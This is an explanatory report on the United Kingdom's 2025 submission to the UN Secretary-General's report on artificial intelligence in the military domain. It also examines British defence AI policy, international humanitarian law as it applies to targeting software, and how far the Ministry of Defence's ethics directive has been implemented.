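# The UK's submission to the UN report on AI in the military domain (A/80/78)

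## What the UN asked for and who replied

In April 2025 the United Kingdom sent the United Nations a short paper on artificial intelligence (AI) in the military domain. The term covers armed robots, but also software that sorts surveillance footage, predicts engine failures, plans supply runs, or proposes targets to a commander. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked every member state for its views, and 31 replied in time to be included in his report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). The replies are in an annex to the 151-page report, numbered A/80/78, with the British text on pages 88 to 92. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the report as the Secretary-General's first on military AI.

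### The resolution behind the request

Guterres was acting on instructions from the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 members has one vote. The Assembly gave those instructions in resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which was its first resolution on military AI. Until then, states had discussed the subject in smaller groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

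In paragraph 1 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies "to matters governed by it" through all stages of the life cycle of military AI. It named the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law in particular. The preamble lists eleven stages, from "pre-design" to decommissioning, including sale and procurement, so a ministry may already have legal obligations when it is buying target-recognition software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Australia (2025) wrote in its reply to the UN that it carries out this check, known as a legal review, "during study, development, acquisition or adoption".

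International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its best-known treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. In its reply, the United Kingdom lists four core principles. Distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids causing suffering beyond that. None of these rules depends on the technology in use, so states can agree that IHL covers AI and still disagree about most of what that implies.

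The Assembly affirmed only that existing law applies to "matters governed by it", meaning wherever it already applied. It did not settle how a commander should judge proportionality when advised by a system whose workings nobody present can explain. Guterres acknowledged in A/80/78 that "important questions on how the law applies remain to be resolved".

In paragraph 7, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses for international peace and security, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It asked him to summarise those views, catalogue existing and emerging proposals for norms, and attach the views in an annex. In paragraph 8, it also asked him to invite international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry to contribute.

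The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea had put the text forward in October 2024. The UN General Assembly's printed draft lists 22 sponsors, including the United Kingdom and the United States. By the day of the first vote, the Dutch delegate said there were more than 60, as UN Press reported in *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, held that vote on 6 November, voting separately on thirteen paragraphs before voting on the whole text. The committee figures below come from its report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024), and the December figures come from the UN General Assembly's voting record.

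| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, paragraph 1 (international law applies) | 142 | 0 | 15 |
| Committee, paragraph 5 (exchanges on "responsible application") | 143 | 2 (Iran, Russia) | 11 |
| Committee, paragraph 7 (request for the report) | 144 | 2 (Argentina, Israel) | 11 |
| Committee, whole text, 6 November 2024 | 165 | 2 (North Korea, Russia) | 6 |
| General Assembly, whole text, 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |

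The UK voted yes all fourteen times in the committee. The vote on the statement that international law applies is probably the most telling. Nobody voted against it, and Russia, which opposed the resolution as a whole, only abstained, along with India, Egypt and twelve others. Russia and Iran were less favourable to paragraph 5, which encourages states to hold exchanges on the "responsible application" of military AI. Some governments distrust the word "responsible".

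### What the request left out

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a definition. States have argued about these weapons for years in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention is a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and not every country is a member.

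The Assembly had run a separate consultation on LAWS a year earlier. It asked for views in December 2023, in resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), and the replies informed the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), published in July 2024. The UK replied to that consultation too, in the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The government wrote that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. By "fully autonomous" it meant weapons that operate without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. This definition is based on how people supervise the machine, unlike the rough one above, which is based on what the machine does. The government also held that existing IHL is the suitable framework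 and that the Geneva group is the right place for the discussion.

Most of the states that replied in 2024 supported some form of prohibition or regulation of autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* cites a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, which found 47 such states among 58 submissions from states or groups of states. The association places the UK among the countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

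Near the start of its 2025 text, the UK sets LAWS aside, saying they have had "extensive and valuable discussions" elsewhere. In doing so, it follows the terms of the request and relies on an answer it had already given. It could still have discussed LAWS, because the Assembly asked states to focus on other areas but did not ban the topic. Several states used their replies to argue that LAWS belong in any discussion of military AI.

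The two subjects are also less distinct in practice than the UN documents suggest. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and advises a commander, for instance on possible targets, while a person takes the decision. If that person has ten seconds and no means of checking the advice, the system differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon. The 2025 consultation therefore still covered decisions about killing, although it left LAWS to the talks in Geneva.

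Two processes outside the UN had already taken up this wider subject. One is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, and it ended with a "Call to Action". The Republic of Korea hosted the second in September 2024, with the UK as a co-host, and it ended with a "Blueprint for Action". A few weeks later, the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea brought the draft resolution to the First Committee. The other process is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. Its ten measures include training personnel, defining what a system is for, and testing it rigorously. The United States counted 58 endorsing states in March 2025.

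*AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits both initiatives with moving the debate beyond lethal autonomous weapons systems, but adds that neither is universal. The main argument for going to the General Assembly is that it includes all UN member states, even those that may vote no, such as Russia and North Korea.

### From the diplomatic note to the printed report

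On 12 February 2025 the Office for Disarmament Affairs sent all member and observer states a note verbale, an unsigned diplomatic note in the third person, asking for their views by 11 April. UNIDIR wrote a briefing note to help governments prepare their answers. The UK's reply is dated the day of the deadline, as are those of Ukraine and the European Union.

A/80/78 followed on 5 June. Its first fourteen pages summarise states' replies and then give Guterres's conclusions. He ends by recommending that states set up a dedicated process on the subject. The remaining pages contain the replies themselves.

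The summary attributes no view to any named state. It uses phrases such as "several States", "many States", "it was suggested" and "the view was expressed", and gives no numbers. It reports that some governments favour a legally binding framework and that others see no need for new legal measures at present, but not which governments or how many hold each view. It also comes "without prejudice" to the position of any individual state. The summary is therefore almost no use as evidence of what the UK thinks, and quoting it as the British view would be guesswork.

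Even the annex differs slightly from what the UK sent. UN editors mostly spelled out abbreviations, but at least one of their changes affects the meaning. The original says "UK Defence always seeks to abide by its legal obligations", and the printed version replaces "UK Defence" with "The United Kingdom armed forces". "UK Defence" is the government's term for the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces together. The obligations listed in the same sentence include employment law, privacy and procurement, which concern civil servants at least as much as soldiers. The change is small, but the original, which the UN keeps online, is the better guide to what the government meant.

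### Who answered, and who answered late

The 31 member states in the annex are Argentina, Austria, Chile, China, Egypt, El Salvador, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Pakistan, Peru, the Republic of Korea, Russia, Serbia, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The European Union replied as well.

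That is about one member state in six, and the sample is lopsided. Egypt is the only African country on the list. Only eleven of the 22 states that sponsored the original draft met the deadline, and Brazil, Canada, Kenya and Türkiye are among the sponsors missing from the annex. Russia had voted against the resolution, and Argentina and Israel had voted against asking for the report, but all three sent in their views on time.

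A second annex holds the replies from everyone else. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the International Committee of the Red Cross come first, followed by twelve entries from civil society, mostly from peace and disarmament groups such as Stop Killer Robots. Three replies come from the research community, including one from UNIDIR. Microsoft is the only company in the annex, although private firms largely build the technology.

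The United States is conspicuously absent from the report, although it did reply. Its submission is in the Office for Disarmament Affairs' online library, which holds all submissions, including late ones. The office printed the views it had received by 11 April, so the American submission presumably arrived after that. Australia's certainly did, since it is dated 7 August 2025, two months after the report came out.

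The American text is undated, but it cites a figure from March 2025 and refers to what the Secretary-General's report "could contribute", so the United States probably finished it before 5 June. Some of its wording also appears in the UN's anonymous summary. The United States promised to resist "restrictions that would stymie legitimate innovation", and the summary uses the same six words to describe a concern raised by "States". The United States also complained that vague standards such as "meaningful human control" threaten to "hamper legitimate research", and the summary attributes the same complaint, in the same three words, to an unnamed party. This is not proof, because another government may have used these phrases too, but the American reply most likely missed the deadline for the annex and reached New York in time for the drafters of the summary to use it. If so, the summary draws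 on at least one important reply that the annex does not include.

### What a submission counts for in law

Like other General Assembly resolutions on such matters, the resolution is a recommendation. The UK's reply, headed "United Kingdom perspectives", is a statement of policy and creates no treaty obligation. A later government could drop the policies in it without breaching any agreement with other states, and no UN body has the task of checking whether the UK does what it described. The duties under IHL that the reply refers to bind the UK through the treaties it has joined and through customary law, and would do so even if it had sent no reply.

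Such papers can have some legal weight. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration, without a treaty, if it intends to be bound. This requires a clear and specific undertaking, and a general account of a country's policy will rarely amount to one. More often, lawyers use official statements as evidence of what a state believes the law to be. Customary international law develops from such beliefs together with what states do. Governments draft with this in mind. Argentina closed its reply by stating for the record that the resolution's reference to the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN agreement from which it had dissociated itself, did not imply Argentine support for the Pact.

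## What the UK told the UN

The UK government's *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges to international peace* covers the benefits of military AI, its dangers, and what Britain promises about its own use, before turning to diplomacy. The government says it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023, and helped to commission the International AI Safety Report of February 2025. It also says it supported work by RAND Europe, by the University of California, Berkeley, and by the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), a body of experts linked to the REAIM summits. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists the British Foreign Office among the organisations that took part in the commission's activities or supported them. The submission ends with suggestions for further talks.

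### Benefits and dangers

The UK's case for military AI is mostly about processing information. Armed forces collect more footage, signals and reports than their analysts can look at, and the UK said software can sort this material "faster and more comprehensively". It argued that AI in surveillance and reconnaissance gives planners a more accurate picture of the area where they intend to operate, which they can use to reduce the impact on civilians. It also expected that using machines to carry supplies or deal with unexploded bombs would keep soldiers out of danger.

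Several of the benefits have little to do with combat. The government cited Ministry of Defence research on peacekeeping, but no particular study, when it described better delivery of healthcare and aid, and drones that watch areas too risky for a permanent post. AI could help inspectors check whether parties are keeping to an arms control treaty or peace agreement. It could track hate speech, propaganda and shifts in public mood online. It could also help a state spot hostile acts below the threshold of war, such as sabotage or cyber intrusions, and work out who was behind them. People who carry out such operations usually count on being able to deny them, so if a state can name the culprit quickly and reliably, the operation achieves less and a rival may decide against it.

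The government wants its own forces to adopt a lot of AI, but it was fairly blunt about the dangers. It wrote that many systems are black boxes, and people often cannot tell why one has produced a particular output. Operators may still trust the output too much. An enemy may "poison" the data, for instance by adding false examples so that the software learns to class a missile launcher as a civilian lorry. Wide access to AI probably makes it easier for states and armed groups to develop new weapons. The government also warned that a rush for advantage could lead countries to use AI in unacceptable ways, but did not say whether the UK might be one of them.

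The UK's submission gives the most attention to escalation. It lists malfunction, opaque behaviour, misread intentions and very short decision times. These could combine if, for example, two armies faced each other across a border and one side's AI-driven drones did something their own commanders did not expect. The other side would have to guess whether this was a fault or the start of an attack, while its own software recommended responding within minutes. The government proposed new protocols and ways to de-escalate.

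The UK listed speed as both a benefit and a danger of military AI. It said AI will "accelerate the tempo and rigour of operational planning" but also "compress decision times dramatically". These are largely the same effect, since an army that plans faster forces its opponent to decide faster. The government did not say how much speed it would give up so that people can still follow events.

### The legal passage

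The UK wrote that "UK Defence always seeks to abide by its legal obligations". The word "seeks" makes little legal difference, since the obligations bind the UK however hard it tries, but it sounds like a hedge because it is possible to seek and fail. The government was firmer about armed conflict, where it said deployment "needs to comply fully with IHL" and the use of any "system or weapon" that does not satisfy the four core principles would violate international law. It had also written in its 2024 paper on LAWS that IHL allows "no waivers or exemptions".

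The phrase "system or weapon" is more interesting than "seeks" because it can cover software that only advises a commander, which is not ordinarily considered a weapon. A government that wanted to avoid applying the law to such software could have written only "weapon".

To see how the four principles apply, suppose a British headquarters has a tool that combines drone footage, phone signals and satellite images, and proposes targets. It flags a warehouse on the edge of a town as a probable ammunition store, with 85 per cent confidence, and recommends a large bomb at noon. The UK government's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level*, last updated in October 2024, sets out what the commander has to consider.

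Under the principle of distinction, the commander must decide whether the warehouse is a military objective. The tool may have flagged it because lorries come and go at night, but this also happens at bakeries. People are harder to classify than buildings. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict Amendment 4* (2011), a civilian loses protection only "for such time as he takes a direct part in hostilities". If the tool marks the caretaker as an "affiliate" of an armed group because he phones its members, those contacts alone don't show that he is taking a direct part in hostilities.

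Necessity requires an attack to have a legitimate purpose. If the enemy emptied the store last week, the building will look the same from above and may still score 85 per cent, but bombing it would achieve nothing.

The principle of humanity also protects enemy soldiers. The guards at the store are lawful targets, but if the tool recommends an incendiary bomb when an ordinary one would destroy the store just as well, the guards would suffer burns unnecessarily.

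The tool also expects the blast to kill four people in the flats next door. The attack is proportionate only if those deaths would not be excessive. They might be excessive if the store holds a few crates of rifles, but not if it supplies next week's offensive. There is no formula for weighing lives against shells, so the software can estimate the deaths but can't judge whether they are excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same date as the British one, that some armed forces already compute such casualty estimates and that commanders use them as one source of information. It added that the people using a system, not the system itself, have to comply with the law.

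### What the legal passage leaves out

The submission's strangest omission is the duty to take precautions in attack. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) gives the customary rule that armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians and "all feasible precautions" to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to them. In the warehouse example, this duty requires someone to ask whether the flats are emptier at ten than at noon, whether a smaller bomb would do, and whether a drone could take another look first.

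The UK almost certainly left out precautions from habit rather than because it rejects the rule. Its military manual lists the same four principles in chapter 2, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aide memoire on the law of armed conflict* (2010) expects all service personnel to know those four. The manual covers precautions later. As the UK government explained in its voluntary report, chapter 5 obliges commanders to choose the weapons and tactics that cause the least incidental damage "commensurate with military success", and tells them to consider things like weather, accuracy and how close civilians are. NATO's targeting doctrine, which the government cites in the same report, names precaution as a fifth principle. The UK has also been a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty, since 1998. Still, a paper on AI should have included precautions, because a fast supply of suggested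 targets makes it difficult to check them before an attack.

The submission also omits legal reviews, which the government had discussed in its 2024 LAWS paper along with the duty to have legal advisers available to commanders. According to the voluntary report, British military lawyers generally review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing it, when it commits to buying it, and when the finished equipment enters service. They also review urgent purchases and weapons that another country has already reviewed. The omission therefore doesn't mean that the UK skips these reviews, but it is unclear whether they cover software that only suggests targets. The ICRC argues that states must review such software whenever it is part of the process of using a weapon, and must update the review whenever a change alters what the software does. All three British milestones come no later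 than the day the equipment enters service, and software keeps changing after that.

The UK's paper does not name human rights law, although the UK had voted for the paragraph of resolution 79/239 that does. The paper's phrase "national and international law" includes human rights law, but its references to IHL do not, because the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict Amendment 3* (2010) treats human rights as "a separate branch of public international law". The distinction matters for some of the benefits that the government listed, such as scanning people's posts for changes in public mood during a peacekeeping mission. IHL applies only in armed conflict, so where there is none, those people's protection would have to come from rights to privacy and free expression.

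The government also did not name any military system, British or foreign, or any war. The UN had asked for views rather than a list of systems, and diplomats avoid embarrassing allies in print, so the omission does not show that the UK lacks such tools or has no opinion about how others use them. But without a named case, readers cannot check the paper's claims about what AI does for civilians.

### Human involvement

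The UK's standard for the human role is "context-appropriate human involvement", which it calls necessary to satisfy its policies, its ethical principles and IHL. The level of involvement depends on the capability, the environment and the use. Varying the level makes some sense. An officer does not need to approve every output of software that predicts when a lorry will need new brakes, and a system that shoots down incoming missiles may leave an operator only a few seconds to object.

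The 2025 paper sets no minimum for human involvement. The 2024 paper on LAWS was more specific, because in it the UK government required authorised, qualified and experienced people to use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what an autonomous system does. It listed relevant circumstances such as time, likely threats and the risks of the system's own behaviour. It also wrote that human involvement "must result in meaningful human control", wording that does not appear in the 2025 paper.

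The change in wording may mean little, since the earlier paper was about weapons and the later one was about every military use of AI. But the later paper also covers software that suggests targets, and the government could have kept the stronger wording for that. The two papers alone don't show whether the government was adjusting to a wider subject or backing away from a phrase that, according to the UN summary, some states considered insufficiently defined.

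Restoring the phrase would not solve everything. In a *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) criticises both "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as vague, according to PRIO's summary. She wants policymakers to specify the purposes, types and targets of human engagement. For the warehouse, that would mean stating who checks the identification, who checks the casualty estimate, and what each must be able to see.

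### The nuclear pledge

The government wrote one sentence on nuclear weapons, promising to maintain "human political control" at all times. It had made the same pledge in its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, which also included the words "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Two months after the strategy, the UK, the United States and France made a broader promise in a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They undertook to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets both 2022 pledges side by side.

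The word "informing" matters because it extends the joint formula to the information behind a decision. If warning software mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack and a prime minister ordered retaliation because of it, the shorter pledge would, on a natural reading, have been kept, since a human politician was in control throughout. Under the joint formula, a person should also have had control over the warning. That formula still allows AI, because a person can be involved by reading information that software has produced. The European Leadership Network (2025) found that the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty seem to agree that humans must take the decision, while foreseeing several ways for AI to support them. The ICRC goes further than these pledges and wants AI decision-support systems kept out of nuclear command and control.

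The shorter sentence of 2025 did not withdraw the longer promise, which the UK had endorsed again seven months earlier in the REAIM Blueprint. Other governments have since been more explicit. In May 2026 the United States reaffirmed that a human would stay "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions, and France recalled the 2022 commitment in its report to the 2026 treaty conference. The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, has no British entry after the Blueprint, but it also omits the UK's 2025 submission, so it may be missing other British statements.

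### Whether AI protects civilians

The UK's most important claim is that AI in surveillance will result in "greater protection for civilians". The UK government explained its reasoning more clearly in the 2024 paper, where it argued that autonomous systems can improve the evidence, analysis and timing behind a decision, and that better decisions comply better with IHL. The argument has merit because attackers sometimes kill civilians when they don't know a building is occupied or mistake one vehicle for another, and more information helps prevent both errors.

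The ICRC agrees with much of this. It wrote that careful use of AI may help armed forces comply with IHL and reduce the risks to civilians. It suggested tools that track where civilians are and alert troops to them, or that recognise protective emblems such as the red cross. It also thought that software could help planners choose the weapon that does the least incidental harm.

The ICRC warns that a model's training data can go out of date soon after the fighting starts, because armies deceive each other and change their methods. Where several systems feed into one another, an early mistake can spread through the whole planning process. Operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even when other information contradicts it, and this gets worse under pressure. The ICRC calls an officer who relies on the output alone a "human rubber stamp". The British government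 had conceded much of this in its own list of dangers. If it expects operators to trust these systems too much, it is hard to see how it can be sure the systems will make civilians safer, unless it has safeguards in mind that it did not describe.

ICRAC (2025), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects the argument more thoroughly. This group of experts in AI, law, philosophy and related fields belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It objects that targeting software learns from loose labels such as "operative" or "affiliate", so it identifies people by statistical association rather than by what they are visibly doing. More data would not fix this, because the categories themselves are faulty. ICRAC also argues that the speed of targeting prevents people from checking it properly. If an officer approves 600 targets in a ten-hour shift instead of 20, the time available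 for each falls from 30 minutes to one.

A further problem is that total civilian deaths can rise even if each strike kills fewer civilians, because a new tool may also lead to more strikes. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a month, each killing two civilians on average. A new tool halves that average to one but finds three times as many targets, and the air force strikes them all. The monthly toll rises from 200 to 300. The UK's argument covers the quality of individual decisions but not how many will be made.

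Most of the public evidence concerns the war in Gaza. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* cited reports by journalists and Human Rights Watch that Israel had used decision-support systems there to suggest people to strike, and that large numbers of suggestions had received only minimal human approval. The campaign blamed this in part for the massive harm to civilians, but acknowledged that few reports exist on how other states use such tools. Guterres was more guarded in the United Nations report, writing that "reported uses" of AI in current conflicts raise concerns about human control. If the reports are right, they show that an army can have a great deal of data and very fast analysis without civilians being any safer, though they don't prove that AI made the killing worse than it would otherwise have been.

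Governments have done little since to settle the matter. In April 2025, the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025) reported a warning from legal scholars that AI decision-support systems remain largely unregulated and get too little scrutiny. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their call in August 2026 for a binding agreement on autonomous and AI-guided weapons. These weapons are distinct from software that advises a human commander.

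The UK's claim could well be true if an army uses the time it saves to check its targets, but is much less likely to be true if it uses that time to find more of them. The government promised both faster planning and better protection without saying which takes priority. The ICRC has asked states to "realistically assess" whether military AI is likely to comply with IHL. The UK could start by publishing, for one tool, how often it flagged civilians whom planners had missed and how often an officer overruled it.

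## The Defence AI Strategy and how far it is carried out

The UK's submission cites domestic policy, above all the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, as evidence that the UK uses AI responsibly. It gives no figures on how the UK's tools perform. The strategy alone is weak evidence because it is mostly a plan for getting more AI into the armed forces. The rules that might restrain the use of AI are in two other documents, a policy statement issued alongside the strategy and a directive of November 2024.

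### From ambition to instruction

In the strategy, the Ministry of Defence set out to "adopt and exploit AI at pace and scale", build closer ties with British AI firms and help shape how AI develops worldwide. It also promised to uphold "the standards, values and norms of the society we serve" in doing so. Under the strategy, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy, the Defence AI Centre handles research and technical questions, and each part of the ministry pursues the AI most relevant to it, according to *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK.

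The Ministry of Defence's policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), contains the five AI Ethical Principles. Each is one sentence long and too general for an engineer to test anything against. The ministry turned them into instructions in a 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), which applies to all ministry staff in every phase of a system's life. The directive is ministry policy rather than an Act of Parliament, so the ministry can rewrite it without a vote.

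The UN submission repeats parts of the directive, including the sentence on legal obligations and the claim that AI makes planning faster and more rigorous. The planning claim comes from the directive's foreword, which the ministry credits to "an AI/Human partnership", so AI may have helped write some of the submission's wording.

The submission seems likely to have left out "meaningful human control" for diplomatic reasons, since governments were disputing the phrase at the UN. It covers more than weapons, but that can't be the reason, because the directive also covers personnel and logistics software and still bases British policy on such control.

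### The five principles, applied to one tool

The Ministry of Defence lists object recognition for surveillance among the uses that the directive covers. An example would be Army software that searches drone footage for missile launchers and marks each one on an analyst's screen. The ministry excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. The magazine Defence and Security describes a similar British programme, Project SPOTTER, which explores automatic detection of objects in classified satellite images.

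The first principle, human-centricity, requires the team to assess the tool's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. Under the directive, the team must identify everyone affected, including civilians and "targets of military action". For the launcher tool, those people are the analysts, the launcher crews and anyone who drives a lorry that looks like a launcher from above.

Responsibility means that named people answer for what the system does and have defined ways to control it. For each agreed use, the team must set out who is accountable and where people exercise control. If the Army first uses the tool to monitor a ceasefire and later to find artillery targets, the team must do this again for the new use.

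The principle of understanding is weaker than it sounds. The relevant people must understand the system and its outputs "appropriately", but the ministry accepts that explaining an individual decision may be "difficult or impossible". It relies on testing instead, and argues that the system's overall performance is what matters. An analyst may therefore know how often the tool is right without knowing why it marked a particular lorry. Test results are a sensible basis for deciding whether to buy the software, but they are less useful to a commander who has to decide what to do about that lorry.

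Under bias and harm mitigation, the people responsible must look for unintended biases in the data, the learning algorithm and the finished model, and reduce the risk of harm from them. For instance, if every lorry in the training footage is a European make, the software may mistake an unfamiliar local one for a launcher.

Reliability, the last principle, requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The team must define the conditions in which the tool will operate, set performance targets for those conditions, and show that the tool meets them. The test results will depend partly on how common launchers are in the test footage. Suppose the tool finds nine launchers in ten and wrongly marks one other vehicle in a hundred. In an area with 10 launchers and 9,990 other vehicles, it will mark 9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so more than nine alerts in ten will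 be false. In a test where half the vehicles were launchers, only about one alert in a hundred from the same tool would be false.

### Who signs off, and what is compulsory

Before building anything, the team must seek legal advice and assess the ethical risks. The assessment produces a rating based on impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve the project. Minor and moderate risks go to the organisation concerned, here the Army, and major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Investment Approvals Committee. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the Ministry of Defence's most senior officials, or exceptionally to ministers.

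The launcher tool could easily get too low a risk rating. The team has to rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". The main safeguard is an analyst who checks each mark. The UK warned the UN that operators may be tired and trust the software. If that happens with this analyst, the Army's system will be riskier than its rating.

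In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to apply as far as possible.

| Step | Force |
|---|---|
| Seek legal advice at the start and at later relevant stages | Must |
| Assess ethical risk at the start and after material changes | Must |
| Keep training, test and verification data separate | Must |
| Collect the verification data separately from the training data | Should, where possible |
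| Involve users in testing, including after retraining | Must |
| Identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator | Should |
| Have an ethics manager and an independent ethics check on large or risky projects | Should |
| Check foreign AI and data against British policy before using them | Must |
| Check how allies would use British AI before sharing it | Should, as far as possible |
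| Halt a system that poses unacceptable ethical risks | Must |

A second source of information and an independent ethics check would probably do the most to protect the lorry driver, but neither is compulsory. A team may also "tailor" a compulsory requirement that its project cannot meet, provided that it assesses and manages the added risk. In a cover note, the ministry called the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

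Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure the right procedures exist. Its board reports on AI ethics every year, with evidence that an auditor could check. A team that followed all this would catch many faults before the tool reached a unit.

### What the ministry has published about compliance

The best public evidence on whether teams follow it is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), which summarises the senior officers' statements. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had appointed an officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described its implementation as "at a formative stage". The main problem in all the statements was a shortage of qualified and experienced people. The ministry also acknowledged a risk of duplicated work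 where organisations lack the maturity to be "intelligent customers", meaning buyers who can judge what a supplier is selling.

This is fairly candid for a government report, and it makes the UN submission look premature. The directive was five months old when the UK cited its policies in April 2025, and six months later the ministry still described the work as groundwork.

The report does not show whether any particular system complied. The ministry named no systems and did not say how many had each risk rating or how many projects it had halted. The senior officers do not test or certify systems themselves. The ministry concluded that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but published no measure of either. It also promised to carry out "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list them.

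In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the government to "proceed with caution". The government replied that caution was already part of its whole approach, as Computer Weekly reported. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* cited the 2022 strategy and policy statement. The directive that turned them into instructions came out only later in 2024, so the government's assurance rested largely on principles that the ministry had not yet spelled out.

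The Commons Defence Committee was more worried about slow progress. It found that Britain's defence AI sector was underdeveloped and that digital infrastructure, data management and skills needed improvement, according to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*. The two committees' concerns are linked, because a shortage of specialists delays projects and also leaves fewer people to check them. The ministry's ethics advisers had already discussed the cost of responsible AI. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) include the remark that "Responsible AI is not free", with training and technical assurance among the things to budget for.

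*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that recent reforms had sped up British defence procurement but had not necessarily dealt with what makes AI different, including the need for specialist judgement to tell whether it works.

Outsiders have had little success checking individual programmes. *Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, includes what the group believes is the first published list of British military AI programmes. Among them are Project Startle for the Royal Navy, an "Intelligent Virtual Assistant" for the RAF's next combat aircraft, and Project Castle, which uses AI in cyber warfare. The group reports that the ministry refused to give details. The ministry argues in the directive that it cannot list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because compliance depends on how a system does its job, not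 what the job is. That is a fair reason not to approve or ban whole categories, but it doesn't justify withholding the results for systems that teams have already assessed.

The ministry may not know the full extent of its own AI use, at least in office work. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November 2026, based on a Freedom of Information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This has little bearing on the battlefield, and the directive leaves low-risk office tools to their users. But the directive also requires staff to label documents and images made with the help of AI, and without central records the ministry will struggle to tell whether they do.

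Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the Army published the conditions in which its launcher tool fails, an enemy would park its launchers in those conditions. The ministry could still publish how many systems it has at each risk rating and how many it has halted, since an enemy would learn almost nothing from those numbers.

### Targeting programmes since the submission

A month after the UK sent its submission, the ministry announced the Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" (mostly weapons). The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised it more than £1 billion. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the government undertook to deliver a basic version in 2026 and accepted a recommendation to have the web itself in place in 2027. RUSI found strong foundations but gaps in implementation,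 and recommended action on a shortage of digital skills, which the ministry's own officers had also reported.

People are supposed to remain involved in the decisions. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, gives a hypothetical example in which a Royal Navy ship detects drones approaching a British base and shoots some down. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. Because the drones are only minutes away, the deciders may be able to do little more than agree.

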